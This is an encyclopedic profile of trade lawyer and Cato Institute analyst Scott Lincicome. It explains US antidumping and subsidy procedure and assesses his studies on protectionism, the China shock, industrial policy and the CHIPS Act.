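# Scott Lincicome: Career and Main Publications

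## Legal training and practice as a trade lawyer

Scott Lincicome is an American trade lawyer and policy analyst. According to PBS's *Scott Lincicome*, he is vice president of general economics at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, where he heads the Herbert A. Stiefel Center for Trade Policy Studies, and writes a column for The Dispatch, an online political magazine. He previously practised international trade law, which deals with tariffs (taxes importers pay on foreign goods) and the rules on when governments may impose them.

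Lincicome earned both his degrees, a BA in political science and a law degree (JD), at the University of Virginia. His official Cato Institute biography, *Scott Lincicome*, doesn't give the years, but OurEnergyPolicy's profile, also titled *Scott Lincicome*, dates the BA to 1998 and the JD to 2004. His first job in the field was as a research assistant in Cato's trade center, where he worked on US trade law and policy from 1998 to 2001. A three-year law course ending in 2004 would have begun in 2001, the year he left that job.

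He then practiced at White & Case, a large international law firm. According to Cato's biography, he spent "two decades" in practice there, but he received his law degree in 2004 and had moved to Cato by 2024. The figure may be rounded up. He may also have joined the firm before he qualified, as some of its staff do, though no source shows that he did. For example, White & Case's *Analysis of the US-Japan Trade Agreement* (2019) lists Naoto Saika as a trade analyst, and Bond, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *United States International Trade*, list Saika as an associate, a junior lawyer. Dated documents place Lincicome at the firm from 2012 to 2019. He was the Washington contact for White & Case's *General Trade Report* (2012; 2015), a monthly bulletin for Japan's trade promotion agency. The Manzella Report's *Scott Lincicome*, an author page on a business site, lists White & Case as his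 employer when it published his articles, the latest of which is from May 2019.

### How an antidumping case runs

Much of a trade lawyer's work in Washington concerns antidumping duties. These are extra tariffs on imports sold below their "normal value" when those sales injure a domestic industry. Normal value is usually the price of the same product in the exporter's home market.

US law divides the decision between two agencies. According to *2015 International Trade Law Decisions* (2016), a law review survey, the Department of Commerce decides whether foreign producers are selling at less than fair value, and the International Trade Commission (ITC), an independent federal agency, decides whether the imports cause or threaten material injury to a US industry. Commerce issues a duty order only if both answers are yes.

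The case begins when US producers, or a union or association acting for them, file a petition with both agencies and attach evidence of low prices and of harm. Commerce then sends the main foreign exporters long questionnaires asking for detailed information about their sales and often their costs. This stage accounts for much of the exporter's legal bill, because if a company fails to answer properly, Commerce may set its rate using whatever facts are available, chosen to the company's disadvantage.

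Commerce uses the answers to compare the company's prices at home and in the United States. For example, a foreign company might sell a valve for $100 at home and $80 in the United States, after Commerce adjusts both prices for freight and similar costs. Commerce divides the $20 difference by the $80 US price to get a dumping margin of 25 percent. A 25 percent duty on an $80 valve is $20, which brings the importer's cost back up to $100.

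Real cases depend on how Commerce calculates the $100. If an exporter sells little or nothing at home, Commerce may construct a normal value from the cost of production plus an amount for profit. The profit rate it chooses can decide the case. Suppose the valve costs $75 to make and sell. If Commerce adds $25 for profit, normal value is $100 and the margin is 25 percent, as before. If it adds only $5, normal value is $80 and there is no dumping.

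The ITC meanwhile looks at the volume of imports, their effect on US prices and the condition of domestic producers. It holds a public hearing where both sides call company executives and economists as witnesses. Under the ITC's *Hearing Protocol*, any interested person may ask to testify, so a lawyer isn't required, but in practice the parties to large cases hire one. A negative vote ends the case, however large the dumping margin. The April 2012 issue of the White & Case bulletin reported such a vote on steel wheels from China.

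If both agencies find against the imports, the importer starts paying deposits at the estimated rate, and the final amount is set later. Each year the parties may ask Commerce for an administrative review, which recalculates the margin from the past year's sales, and the importer then owes more or gets money back. These reviews can keep lawyers working on a single order for many years.

Either side may challenge the agencies' findings in the US Court of International Trade in New York. Without repeating the investigation, the court decides whether the agency followed the law and had substantial evidence for its conclusions. If not, it usually "remands" the case, or sends it back for the agency to redo. The shrimp producer Thai I-Mei, which came under a duty order on Thai shrimp in 2005, went through this twice over the profit figure in its constructed value. After the second ruling, more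 than four years into the order, Commerce announced in the Federal Register (2009) that it would remove Thai I-Mei's shrimp from the order if the ruling stood.

Once customs officials fix the final duty on a shipment, a later court victory generally cannot change it, so litigants in these suits ask for an injunction to delay that step. In the US Court of International Trade's *Ad Hoc Shrimp Trade Action Committee v. United States* (2008), the American shrimpers' group had won such an injunction, and Thai I-Mei wanted its own shipments released from it, arguing that an injunction from 2005 already covered them. Judge Wallach refused. The earlier injunction concerned the original investigation and the later one concerned the first annual review, so the later one was not redundant. Thai I-Mei had also conceded that it would suffer no commercial harm if it lost the motion.

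Later that month, the same US Court of International Trade ruled on a suit by several exporters over the Commerce Department's annual review of Chinese brake rotors. Commerce had 27 companies to examine but looked at only a sample, weighting the odds of selection by size. The court upheld part of the review and sent the rest back to Commerce.

### Subsidy cases, WTO disputes and presidential tariffs

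A countervailing duty is an extra tariff meant to offset a foreign government's subsidy to an exporter. The procedure resembles an antidumping case, with the same two agencies and a similar injury test, but Commerce measures the subsidy instead of comparing prices. If a company receives a $1 million grant and has $20 million in sales, the subsidy rate is 5 percent. The foreign government must also answer questionnaires, which is one reason trade lawyers have governments as clients.

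US producers often file both kinds of petition at once. The US International Trade Commission's *Hardwood and Decorative Plywood From China, Indonesia, and Vietnam* (2026) covers six investigations, one of each kind for each country. When both duties apply, they can offset the same subsidy twice, because a subsidy may lower the export price and so increase the dumping margin. Lawyers call this a "double remedy". China took the issue to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and won, and in April 2012 White & Case told its Japanese readers that Commerce had missed the deadline for complying.

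WTO dispute settlement is the organization's procedure for ruling on whether a member government has broken trade rules. Only governments can bring a case, though companies with money at stake often help prepare it. The complaining government first asks for consultations, and if those fail, a panel hears the case. The loser could appeal to a standing Appellate Body until December 2019, when that body stopped taking new appeals. If the complaining government wins, it gets a ruling that the other side should change the measure, but no refund of past duties. It can seek permission to retaliate if the other side does not make the change.

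Such a ruling can still change what a particular company pays. In the shrimp case, Thailand challenged a US practice called "zeroing". Suppose the valve exporter makes two sales, one at $80 and one at $110, against a normal value of $100. With zeroing, Commerce counts the $20 shortfall on the first sale but counts the $10 excess on the second as zero, so the margin is 20/190, or about 10.5 percent. If the $110 sale offsets the $80 sale, the margin is 10/190, or about 5.3 percent. Thailand won, and the US Department of Commerce (2009) recalculated the Thai margins after taking briefs from the American petitioner and both exporters concerned.

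Two other US laws let the president act without a petition from an industry. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows import restrictions on national security grounds after an investigation by Commerce. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the president economic powers in a declared emergency, and President Trump invoked it for the broad tariffs of 2025. In cases under these laws, lawyers argue over how far the president's authority reaches and even over which court should hear the case. Trade Law Daily reported that a federal district court in California dismissed the state's suit against the IEEPA tariffs because the judge concluded that only the Court of International Trade could hear it.

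### Lincicome's own practice

Lincicome worked across most of this system. The *About Me* page of his blog, dated 2009 but later revised, lists litigation before Commerce, the ITC, the Court of International Trade, the European Commission (which runs the European Union's antidumping cases) and the WTO. His clients were both companies and governments, and he also advised them on trade agreements, complying with WTO rules and the terms under which countries join the organization.

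Public sources give the forums where Lincicome practiced and the types of client he represented, but not his cases. His biographies name no clients and report no results, and the court opinions that list White & Case's trade lawyers name other people. For example, the firm represented a group of Thai shrimp exporters for years. Its lawyers in the US Court of International Trade's *Ad Hoc Shrimp Trade Action Committee v. United States* (2009) were Walter Spak, Christopher Corr and Jay Campbell, and Campbell was its only lawyer listed in the same court's *Andaman Seafood Co., Ltd. v. U.S.* (2011). Lincicome's absence from these opinions is weak evidence about what he did, since opinions list the counsel who appeared and leave out colleagues who drafted briefs or handled the agency stage, but it means the opinions can't be used to check his record as a litigator. His free-trade views also don't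 show that he always acted for importers and foreign exporters, since Legal 500, a directory of law firms, describes the White & Case practice as often representing both petitioners and respondents.

Lincicome's Cato biography mentions that he helped multinational companies arrange their transactions to fit trade rules. White & Case's 2019 paper on the US-Japan agreement, which listed his colleagues as contacts, is a fair example of such advice. In it, the firm explained that a flat-panel television made in Japan with foreign parts would qualify for the lower US tariff only if those parts, apart from a small allowance, changed tariff classification at the six-digit level during production. The abandoned Trans-Pacific Partnership would have let a television qualify by having enough local value, but this agreement did not. The firm also explained that many of the US tariff cuts were only partial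 because the Trump administration wanted to put the deal into effect without a vote in Congress. The statute it relied on let the president abolish duties of 5 percent or less but only halve higher ones, so 169 products were to become duty-free and 72 were to have their duties halved. Carmakers received no express promise of protection from Section 232 tariffs.

### The McCain campaign and teaching at Duke

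In 2008 Lincicome was a senior trade policy adviser to the presidential campaign of Senator John McCain, the Republican nominee. Lincicome says he organized the campaign's trade policy team, advised it routinely and spoke publicly on its behalf. According to his biography at the Acton Institute, a free-market think tank, he advised members of Congress and candidates from 2007 onward.

McCain was an unusually open free-trader for a candidate that year. Griswold (2008), who then ran the Cato trade center where Lincicome had been an assistant, noted McCain's support for agreements with Colombia and South Korea and called him one of the few politicians to praise the benefits of import competition for consumers. The McCain Campaign's *In Case You Missed It* (2008) circulated a newspaper column that praised him for defending free trade at a town-hall meeting in Ohio, where eight in ten voters thought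 the North American trade agreement had cost the state jobs. It is impossible to tell how much of this came from Lincicome, because McCain had long held such views and no available document ties a particular speech or proposal to his adviser.

Lincicome also taught at Duke University in North Carolina. As a visiting lecturer, he taught an undergraduate course on the politics and policy of international trade, and he was still teaching trade policy there in October 2018, according to *Scott Lincicome*, a guest biography from the interview series Conversations with Bill Kristol. He is also a senior visiting lecturer at Duke's law school, where he has taught international trade law. The dates of the law course are uncertain. Duke University's *LAW 361*, the catalogue page for International Trade Law, covers the spring terms of 2022 to 2024 and lists Rachel Brewster and Timothy Meyer as the recent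 instructors, so he probably taught it earlier or under another course number.

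## Posts at the Cato Institute and studies of trade

Lincicome went from outside contributor to head of a department at Cato in about ten years. According to his Cato Institute biography, he became an adjunct scholar, a title for affiliated writers who are not on the staff, in 2013. He still held that title in August 2017, when *Doomed to Repeat It* (Lincicome, 2017) also listed him as a trade attorney and an adjunct professor at Duke's law school. By July 2020 he had left legal practice and become a senior fellow in economic studies, the title he used in *Testing the "China Shock"* (Lincicome, 2020), a study of trade with China. He still used it in January 2021, in a journal version of the same study (Lincicome, 2021).

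Daniel Ikenson, who spent over 20 years at Cato, ran the Stiefel Center before Lincicome, with a team of lawyers, economists and political scientists. Ikenson had left by March 2021, when the research firm ndp | analytics announced that it had hired him. By April 2022, Lincicome was directing both the center and Cato's work on general economics, according to the author note in Lincicome and Carrillo Obregon's *The (Updated) Case for Free Trade* (2022). He became vice president between then and September 26, 2023, when the Colorado radio station KOA listed him with that title on its page *Scott Lincicome with Cato Institute on International Trade & Globalization*.

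At Cato, Lincicome works on trade, subsidies and industrial policy, manufacturing and supply chains, and "economic dynamism", roughly how easily people and companies can change what they do. Cato is a nonprofit funded by private donations, mostly from individuals, and takes no government money. It has opposed tariffs for decades, so the conclusions of his studies are unsurprising. Their value depends on the evidence he cites, nearly all of which is other people's research.

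He began writing for Cato while still at White & Case. He and Ikenson wrote *Audaciously Hopeful* (2009), on how President Obama could restore political support for trade, and *Beyond Exports* (2011), which argues that free-traders should defend imports as well as exports. In *Countervailing Calamity* (2012), on the global spread of subsidies, he called the United States one of the largest subsidizers.

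### The record of American protection

In the 2017 paper, Lincicome asked whether American tariffs and quotas had ever reduced imports, created jobs, revived industries or opened markets abroad, as their supporters promised. He surveyed published research on three periods, divided at 1947, when the United States joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and 1995, when the WTO replaced it.

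He makes his weakest claims about the first period. Before the Civil War the results were mixed, and he quotes the economist Brad De Long's suggestion that tariffs may have paid for themselves by raising the world price of American cotton. For the decades after the war, he relies on economists who credit the country's growth to other causes. For example, Yeo Joon Yoon attributed 47 percent of growth between 1870 and 1913 to the expanding labor force and found that tariffs had no significant effect. Lincicome also thinks little can be learned from this era, partly because the government then depended on tariffs for revenue and could not set them high enough to keep imports out.

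The best-known figure in the Cato Institute paper is an average from several studies of particular import restrictions between 1950 and 1990. These restrictions cost American consumers an average of $620,000 a year, in 2017 dollars, for each job supposedly saved, while a typical factory worker earned about $41,000.

Consumers lose more than the country does, however, because part of their money goes to domestic producers and the Treasury. Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Ann Elliott, whose 1994 study Lincicome uses, estimated that consumers lost $32 billion in 21 highly protected sectors in 1990, while producers gained $16 billion and the government $6 billion. The net loss was $10 billion, less than a third of the consumer loss. At the same ratio, a consumer loss of $620,000 per job would mean a net loss of about $190,000. This adjustment is rough because the $620,000 average also draws on other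 studies, but the net loss would still be far more than the $41,000 the job pays.

Protection also seldom revived the industry. During the years of protection, imports fell in only two of the 21 sectors and employment rose in only six. Robert Lawrence and Paula DeMasi found that of 16 industries given temporary relief from imports, only one, bicycles, grew after the relief ended, while eleven shrank. They might have shrunk faster without help, though. The Congressional Budget Office concluded in 1986 that barriers had raised output, employment and profits in four protected industries above what they would otherwise have been, but that none had recovered. The evidence is therefore strong that tariffs seldom revive a declining industry, but weaker that they fail to slow its decline.

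Lincicome gives particular attention to Harley-Davidson, which supporters of tariffs often cite as a success. In 1983 the government put tariffs of up to 45 percent on imported motorcycles with engines of 700cc or more. Honda, Suzuki and Yamaha responded by building bikes of 695cc to 699cc, and Kawasaki moved more assembly to its American plant. Harley mostly made much larger motorcycles. The economists Taiju Kitano and Hiroshi Ohashi attributed 6 percent of the company's sales recovery to the tariff.

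Lincicome's evidence on opening foreign markets is less one-sided than he suggests. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the government retaliate against foreign trade barriers. Thomas Bayard and Elliott counted at least partial success in 35 of 72 cases between 1975 and 1994, which isn't obviously a bad record for a bargaining threat. Lincicome stresses that retaliation worked in only 2 of 12 cases, but these were probably the hardest, since the threat had already failed. His comparison with the WTO is stronger, because the United States had won more than 85 percent of the disputes it litigated there and the losing governments had nearly always complied.

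The costs of protection look much the same after 1995. President Obama's tariff on Chinese tires, which started at 35 percent in 2009, cost buyers $1.1 billion in 2011 and saved at most 1,200 jobs, or about $900,000 a job. Thailand, Indonesia and Mexico shipped more tires to replace the Chinese ones, and China retaliated against American chicken. Lincicome concluded that protection had never clearly been a substantial cause of American prosperity. He expected it to work even less well in the future, because American factories now use more imported parts and other governments can retaliate lawfully through the WTO.

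### Was normal trade with China a mistake?

In 2020 Lincicome took up the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports from 1999 to 2011. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson had found that it did lasting damage to particular American communities. Lincicome told Dollar (2020), a Washington Times reporter, that their research had been "pretty shocking for my profession". Critics blamed a 2000 law that gave China "permanent normal trade relations" (PNTR), meaning the same low tariffs as most other countries without a yearly vote in Congress. Senator Tom Cotton has since proposed a bill to revoke that status and calls China's entry into the WTO a historic mistake.

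Autor, Dorn and Hanson divided the country into 722 local labor markets and measured how exposed each was to Chinese imports, based on the industries its people worked in. If imports from China surge in furniture but not in aircraft, for example, a town that makes furniture is heavily exposed and one that makes aircraft is not. If employment then falls by 3 percent in the furniture town and 1 percent in the aircraft town, the economists attribute the 2-point difference to the imports. They found that exposed places lost factory jobs and that many of the workers, especially those without degrees, became unemployed or stopped looking for work instead of finding jobs elsewhere. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that they estimated the national loss at as many as 2.4 million jobs by 2011.

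A comparison like this leaves out anything that affects both towns equally. If cheap Chinese goods leave every household with more to spend, the 2 points don't include that gain. Much of Lincicome's reply is about these missing gains. He cites Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager, who estimated that Chinese competition saved American consumers $202 billion between 2000 and 2007. He puts this at $101,250 per manufacturing job lost, but that figure comes from dividing by an estimated two million lost jobs, only about half of which were in manufacturing. The saving per manufacturing job would be about twice as large.

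Lincicome made the correction about manufacturing himself in *Getting the 'China Shock' Right* (2024), a column in The Dispatch revisiting the dispute. He also reported that Autor, Dorn and Hanson had since added consumer savings to their calculations. With those savings included, only 82 of the 722 areas, with 6.3 percent of the population, ended up worse off.

#### How many jobs did China cost?

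Lincicome also argues that the job losses were smaller than people think. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro, who modeled the whole economy instead of comparing towns, attributed to China about 15 percent of the fall in factory employment from 2000 to 2007. Adam Jakubik and Victor Stolzenburg found a third fewer job losses than Autor's team when they counted only the part of Chinese goods' value that was added in China.

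In *The Cost of Trade With China* (2019), the policy analyst Samuel Hammond had already objected to Lincicome's use of such studies. He pointed out that under Jakubik and Stolzenburg's lower estimate, China still caused 45 percent of the fall in factory employment, compared with 60 percent by the older measure. Hammond also objected to a chart of manufacturing's share of all jobs, which shows a smooth decline over decades. But the number of factory workers stayed near 18 million from 1965 to 2000 and then fell 18 percent in six years. Hammond is right that the number of workers matters more here than manufacturing's share of jobs, because a laid-off worker gains nothing from growth in other industries unless he can get a job in one of them.

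Lincicome and Hammond disagree partly because they count different things. In the 2020 paper, Lincicome cites a calculation that China accounted for less than a fifth of involuntary job losses in manufacturing. Hammond cites Autor, Dorn and Hanson's 2013 estimate that China accounted for 55 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment between 2000 and 2007. Suppose factories lay off 100 people and hire 70, so employment falls by 30. If imports caused 15 of the layoffs, they caused 15 percent of the layoffs but half of the fall in employment. Lincicome's statement in the 2024 column that nobody attributes most of the lost factory jobs to China is therefore too strong. Still, 55 percent is a high estimate. In the abstract of the same paper, the three economists put China's share at a quarter for 1990 to 2007.

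#### Did the law of 2000 matter?

Even if Chinese competition eliminated many American jobs, the law granting China permanent normal trade relations (PNTR) may not have caused those losses. The United States had applied normal tariffs to Chinese goods every year since 1980, and China's exports to the United States grew more than sixfold in the decade before PNTR. In 1999 the House of Representatives voted 260 to 170 against ending this arrangement. Lincicome accepts that a permanent guarantee probably sped up imports, but he cites Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão's finding that it explains only about a third of their growth from 2000 to 2005. He gives more weight to China's reforms, including tariff cuts that made parts cheaper for its exporters.

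Hammond relies on Justin Pierce and Peter Schott, who found that companies held back from investing in China because they thought Congress might end the low tariffs. Lincicome cites other economists who put the risk at an average of 5.5 percent a year between 1990 and 2001, and at 1.4 percent in 2001. Because a factory takes many years to pay for itself, even a small annual risk can matter. If the risk is independent from year to year, the chance of losing the low tariff at least once in ten years is 43 percent at the average rate and 13 percent at the 2001 rate. Pierce and Schott's account is therefore plausible for much of the 1990s, but less so for the period just before the law.

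Lincicome's strongest argument is that the United States would otherwise have imported many of the same goods from other countries. Phil Levy, an economist in the George W. Bush administration, heard two requests for special tariffs on Chinese goods. In both, importers showed that they could switch to countries such as Vietnam, India or Brazil, and one expected to move production in three weeks. Levy saw no benefit for American workers and advised against the tariffs. Trade figures also support the argument. China's share of US manufactured imports rose from 3.6 to 26.4 percent between 1990 and 2017, while the share from the rest of the Pacific Rim fell from 43.5 to 21.1 percent. But total imports were growing, so these import shares don't rule out harm to American producers from Chinese goods.

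Refusing PNTR would not have kept China out of the WTO. The United States could have kept its yearly vote, but then its exporters would have lost the benefit of the commitments China made on joining. Excluding China would have required support from other members, most of which wanted it to join. Hammond replies that Congress still had a choice, and that Lincicome's dislike of the alternatives doesn't make them impossible.

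Hammond and Lincicome are closer on what to do now. Hammond doesn't want to revoke PNTR and blames weak support for displaced workers more than trade itself. Lincicome wants to make it easier for workers to adjust, and Cato's *Empowering the New American Worker* (2022) sets out market-based proposals for doing so. He also points out that Autor, Dorn and Hanson don't recommend tariffs. In 2021 they wrote that they knew of "no research that would justify ex-post protectionist trade measures" to help workers hurt by past imports. Strain (2024), in *Protectionism is Failing and Wrongheaded*, goes further than Lincicome by rejecting the view that free trade has substantially reduced employment.

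### The general case for free trade, and Greer's reply

In 2022 Lincicome and Alfredo Carrillo Obregon, a research associate at the Stiefel Center, argued that the case for free trade still held on economic, geopolitical and moral grounds, despite the rise of China, the pandemic and new worries about national security.

The economic argument starts from comparative advantage, the principle that countries gain by specializing in the goods they give up least to produce. Suppose an American worker can make 10 shirts or 5 pieces of software in a month, and a Guatemalan worker can make 4 shirts or 1 piece of software. The American is better at both, but gives up 2 shirts to make a piece of software, while the Guatemalan gives up 4. If the American trades one piece of software for 3 Guatemalan shirts, each country gains one shirt compared with making both goods itself.

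The Cato Institute paper uses an estimate from the Peterson Institute for International Economics that expanded trade between 1950 and 2016 was worth $2.1 trillion to the United States, or about $18,000 per household. That estimate includes trade that grew because shipping and communications got cheaper, so tariff cuts account for only part of the gain. The International Trade Commission's estimate for US trade agreements since 1985 is $98.3 billion, about a twentieth as much. The paper's figure of 40.6 million jobs that trade "supports" includes jobs held by many people who would have had other work without trade.

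The moral argument is that tariffs unfairly take money from everyone at home to help a few politically powerful industries, and that trade helps the world's poor. Between 1993 and 2018, the share of workers in low- and middle-income countries who lived in extreme poverty fell from 41.7 to 9.8 percent. Trade contributed to this, though the figures don't separate its effect from that of other reforms. The geopolitical argument is that countries that trade more fight less. Lincicome and Carrillo Obregon cite several studies that support it. But two months before they published, Russia invaded Ukraine despite its large energy trade with Europe, so trade is at best one restraint among several.

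On China, they recommended removing the recent tariffs, bringing more WTO cases and rebuilding the Appellate Body. Lincicome returned to the subject with his Cato colleague Clark Packard in *Course Correction* (2023). Cato began an essay series, *Defending Globalization*, the same year. Packard (2024) cited his own essay in the series, on China's economic troubles, in testimony to the Senate.

Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative and one of the officials responsible for President Trump's tariffs, thinks the economics behind such recommendations is out of date. In *Trade theory must catch up with tariffs*, published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Greer (2026) argued that trade models often assume full employment and workers who move easily between jobs and regions, and that most leave out health. He cites Amy Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that places with average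 exposure to Mexican imports under the North American trade agreement had a sustained 0.68 percent rise in yearly mortality, mostly among working-age men. By their calculation, this harm outweighed the gains that a leading study had credited to the agreement.

Lincicome published his papers before that research, and they don't adequately address it. He weighs prices, wages and jobs but doesn't put a value on lives lost. Hammond had raised a similar problem in 2019, citing Pierce and Schott's finding that suicides rose in counties more exposed to PNTR. Greer's complaint that models assume workers change jobs easily applies less to the studies Lincicome prefers, since Caliendo and colleagues built slow adjustment into their model and still found a net gain.

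Greer also has better evidence about workers than Lincicome had in 2020. Lincicome cited a Brookings Institution report that 115 of 185 counties with unusually heavy manufacturing employment in 1970 had made a successful transition by 2016. Autor, Dorn and Hanson have since published a follow-up with two co-authors and data through 2019. They studied places and people separately, Michigan Public (2025) reported. According to Greer's summary, jobs eventually returned to the affected places, but they required less skill and went to different people, and the original factory workers never recovered their earnings. A county can therefore count as a success in the Brookings report while the people who lost their jobs there are still worse off.

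None of this shows that tariffs would help those people, and Greer's case for that is weaker. He says that policymakers had left tariffs "untried" for about 30 years, but in a 2017 paper Lincicome counted 373 antidumping and countervailing duty orders in force in October 2016, about half of them on iron and steel. One study covered in that paper estimated that high steel prices, caused partly by President Bush's tariffs, eliminated 200,000 American jobs in 2002, more than the whole steel industry employed.

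Greer's main positive argument is that companies build factories inside a tariff wall to avoid paying the tariff, an effect the International Monetary Fund's model leaves out. He credits President Reagan's limits on Japanese cars with over 100,000 new American jobs by the 1990s. Lincicome cites a Brookings estimate that the same limits reduced car-industry employment by 31,000 in 1983, because higher prices cut sales. Both could be true, since the loss came early and Greer counts jobs at plants that opened later. But Greer would need to show how many of those plants Japanese companies would have built anyway, and how many jobs the new plants took from older American ones.

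They also interpret the trade balance differently. Lincicome and Carrillo Obregon found that when the deficit with China shrank between 2016 and 2019, deficits with Vietnam, Mexico and other suppliers grew by almost as much. Greer reports that the deficit with China fell 32 percent in 2025 and that the total goods deficit has been lower than a year earlier in every month since April 2025. If his figures are right, imports have not simply moved to other countries this time, though a deficit can shrink because Americans buy less or because factories produce more.

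## Studies of industrial policy and semiconductors

In *Manufactured Crisis* (2021), Lincicome disputed the claim that the United States had lost so much industry that it could no longer supply itself in a war or pandemic. Eight months later, he and Huan Zhu published *Questioning Industrial Policy* with the Cato Institute, a longer case against government plans for manufacturing. The CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing and research, became law in 2022, and Lincicome has since applied the same arguments to chips.

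### Deindustrialization and national security

Factory jobs and manufacturing's share of the economy have both fallen. Lincicome thinks neither figure measures how much the country could make in an emergency, so he looks at output. Between 1997 and 2018, the value that American makers of durable goods (such as metals, machinery and aircraft) added to their materials rose 109 percent after inflation. A faster computer counts as more output in official figures, which inflates such numbers, but Lincicome still found a rise of more than 60 percent when he left out computers and electronics.

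These totals can't show whether the country makes enough of a particular product, such as chips. American companies had nearly half of the world's chip sales, but only 12.5 percent of chipmaking capacity was in the United States. The two figures differ because many American companies design chips and pay factories abroad to make them. Lincicome gave both figures but relied mostly on sales, profits and investment. He also noted that US chip companies did only 5.6 percent of their manufacturing in China, but that figure doesn't cover the danger to factories in Taiwan. He saw no significant long-term security threat, and particularly none that subsidies could reduce, since a chip factory takes years to build.

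In his 2021 paper, Lincicome described Intel, the main American manufacturer of advanced chips, as financially healthy despite delays to its newest chips. That judgment now looks too favorable. In an August 2025 column for the Cato Institute, *Government's Intel Stake Is Antithetical to American Greatness*, he called Intel "a technological laggard for more than a decade". By that account, it was already behind when he wrote the 2021 paper.

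Lincicome accepts that security can justify supporting an industry. He applies a test from Milton and Rose Friedman, who wanted supporters of a security tariff to show that it was the cheapest way to reach a specific goal. In Truth on the Market's 2025 interview *Perspectives on Industrial Policy*, he agreed that the United States shouldn't buy tanks and planes from Chinese manufacturers and accepted the case for making critical defense goods at home. He rejected the 2018 tariffs on steel from NATO allies as an abuse of the security exception, and mentioned a senator who had called Chinese garlic a security threat.

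### What counts as industrial policy

In the same interview, Lincicome defined industrial policy as targeted government intervention to correct perceived market failures in manufacturing. The 2021 paper with Zhu uses a stricter, four-part definition. The policy must concern manufacturing, favor particular companies or industries, aim for measurable commercial results better than the market would produce, and require that those results occur domestically. This definition includes a subsidy for American solar-panel makers but excludes a carbon tax.

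This definition excludes basic research and weapons purchases, which account for many of the successes that supporters cite. For example, the Pentagon paid for an early computer network that contributed to the internet, but it did so to link computers doing defense work and had no plan for a commercial product. Lincicome also excludes Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, because the company developed it without federal research money and the government agreed only to buy finished doses.

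He applies the four parts less strictly to failures than to successes, which makes his list of failures longer. He counts the government's 2020 push for ventilators as a failure, although it too was an emergency effort to obtain medical supplies. In 2024 testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, he listed the antidumping law as industrial policy, but that law sets no production or employment target for the industries that use it.

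### Why he expects it to fail

Lincicome first objects that officials would need to know which products will matter years from now. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that this kind of knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that prices bring it together better than a planner can. In the 1980s, American officials thought memory chips were vital and restricted Japanese imports, expecting American companies to enter the business. But those companies were leaving it for microprocessors and chip design, where they saw better prospects. The restrictions raised Japanese chipmakers' profits and helped South Korean companies become world leaders.

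Even a well-chosen program is subject to political pressure. If a subsidy takes $1 from each of 100 million taxpayers and gives $100 million to one company, the company has good reason to hire lobbyists and the taxpayers have little reason to notice. Solyndra, a solar-panel maker, spent almost $1.8 million on lobbyists while the Energy Department reviewed its application for a federally guaranteed loan. It received $535 million and later failed. This case alone proves little, since companies with good projects also lobby. Lincicome cites better evidence from the 2009 stimulus, where politically connected companies were 64 percent more likely to win grants, and their grants created no additional jobs at the state level.

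Congress and the agencies also add conditions, such as buying American materials or paying set wages. Federal environmental impact statements take 4.5 years on average. Once money reaches enough congressional districts, a failing program is hard to stop. Linda Cohen and colleagues, who were sympathetic to industrial policy, examined six federal programs to develop commercial technology. They judged only one worthwhile, and the government canceled it before it was finished.

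The Cato Institute paper then adds up costs that official accounts leave out. In 2014 the Energy Department reported an $810 million profit on its green energy loans but ignored the interest the Treasury paid to fund them. With that interest included, the loans lost $780 million. The department also committed $3.49 billion to ten carbon capture projects. Three were still active in 2018, and Lincicome considers only one a success.

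Lastly, he asks what private investors would have done anyway. One study he cites followed 25 clean-energy startups that a federal research agency funded in 2010. They obtained more patents than similar companies but were not clearly more likely to raise venture capital, be acquired or go public.

Howard Pack and Kamal Saggi, two economists Lincicome relies on, point out that nobody knows how Japan would have grown without its industrial policy, which makes the policy's effect hard for either side to establish. Lincicome agrees that existing studies can't settle whether such policies work overall. His opposition to new ones therefore depends on requiring supporters to prove their case. That is reasonable when supporters are asking for public money, but it doesn't show that the policies fail.

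### The CHIPS Act and the Arizona factories

The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion in grants, loans and loan guarantees for chip factories. It also included about $24 billion in tax credits, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *The Political Economy of the CHIPS and Science Act*. Lincicome opposed these subsidies. In a March 2023 column on the Cato Institute website, he granted that worries about the cost of building in the United States had "some merit", but thought the Commerce Department's conditions would raise that cost further.

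Companies asking for more than $150 million in subsidies had to explain how they would provide childcare for their factory and construction workers, and had to share unexpectedly high profits with the government. The Commerce Department also favored applicants that gave up buying back their own shares. Lincicome argued that if the subsidies were a hedge against an imminent invasion of Taiwan, the government shouldn't add conditions that could delay factories by months or years.

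Lincicome expected little from the law even without the conditions. Goldman Sachs had estimated that the law might raise the American share of world chip capacity by less than 1 percent, because a new factory costs 44 percent more to build and run in the United States than in Taiwan. The industry itself forecast a gain of 2 percentage points.

The best evidence so far comes from Arizona, where Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading maker of advanced chips, is building several factories. Reason's *Taiwanese Company Demands U.S. Taxpayers Cover the Higher Costs of Making Semiconductors* reported that TSMC had postponed production until at least 2025 while seeking up to $15 billion in federal support. *Chips in the Desert* (Bue, 2026) described repeated construction delays, strained financing, and conflict between Taiwanese supervisors and union workers over working hours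 and safety.

Lincicome was right about high costs and delays, but it is less clear that the government's conditions caused them. TSMC blamed weak revenue and a shortage of skilled workers, though Lincicome had warned that rules favoring union labor would make such a shortage worse.

He was wrong to suggest that the conditions might scare off investment, at least in TSMC's case. The company first promised $12 billion, later raised this to $65 billion, and added another $100 billion in March 2025. American Compass' *Chipping Away* credits the subsidies, and Mike Schmidt calls the law a "critical catalyst". But according to the Belfer Center's *Beyond Rhetoric* (2025), an official in the first Trump administration had personally lobbied TSMC to build in Arizona before the 2022 law passed. The same official was helping to pass an earlier act that authorized chip grants, so TSMC may already have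 expected some money. TSMC promised the last $100 billion while President Trump was attacking the subsidies, and the Belfer Center quotes him calling the CHIPS Act a "horrible, horrible thing" the day after the announcement. The law therefore most plausibly influenced the $53 billion increase in between. All these sums are promises, and much of the construction is still to come.

### Export controls and the share of chip sales

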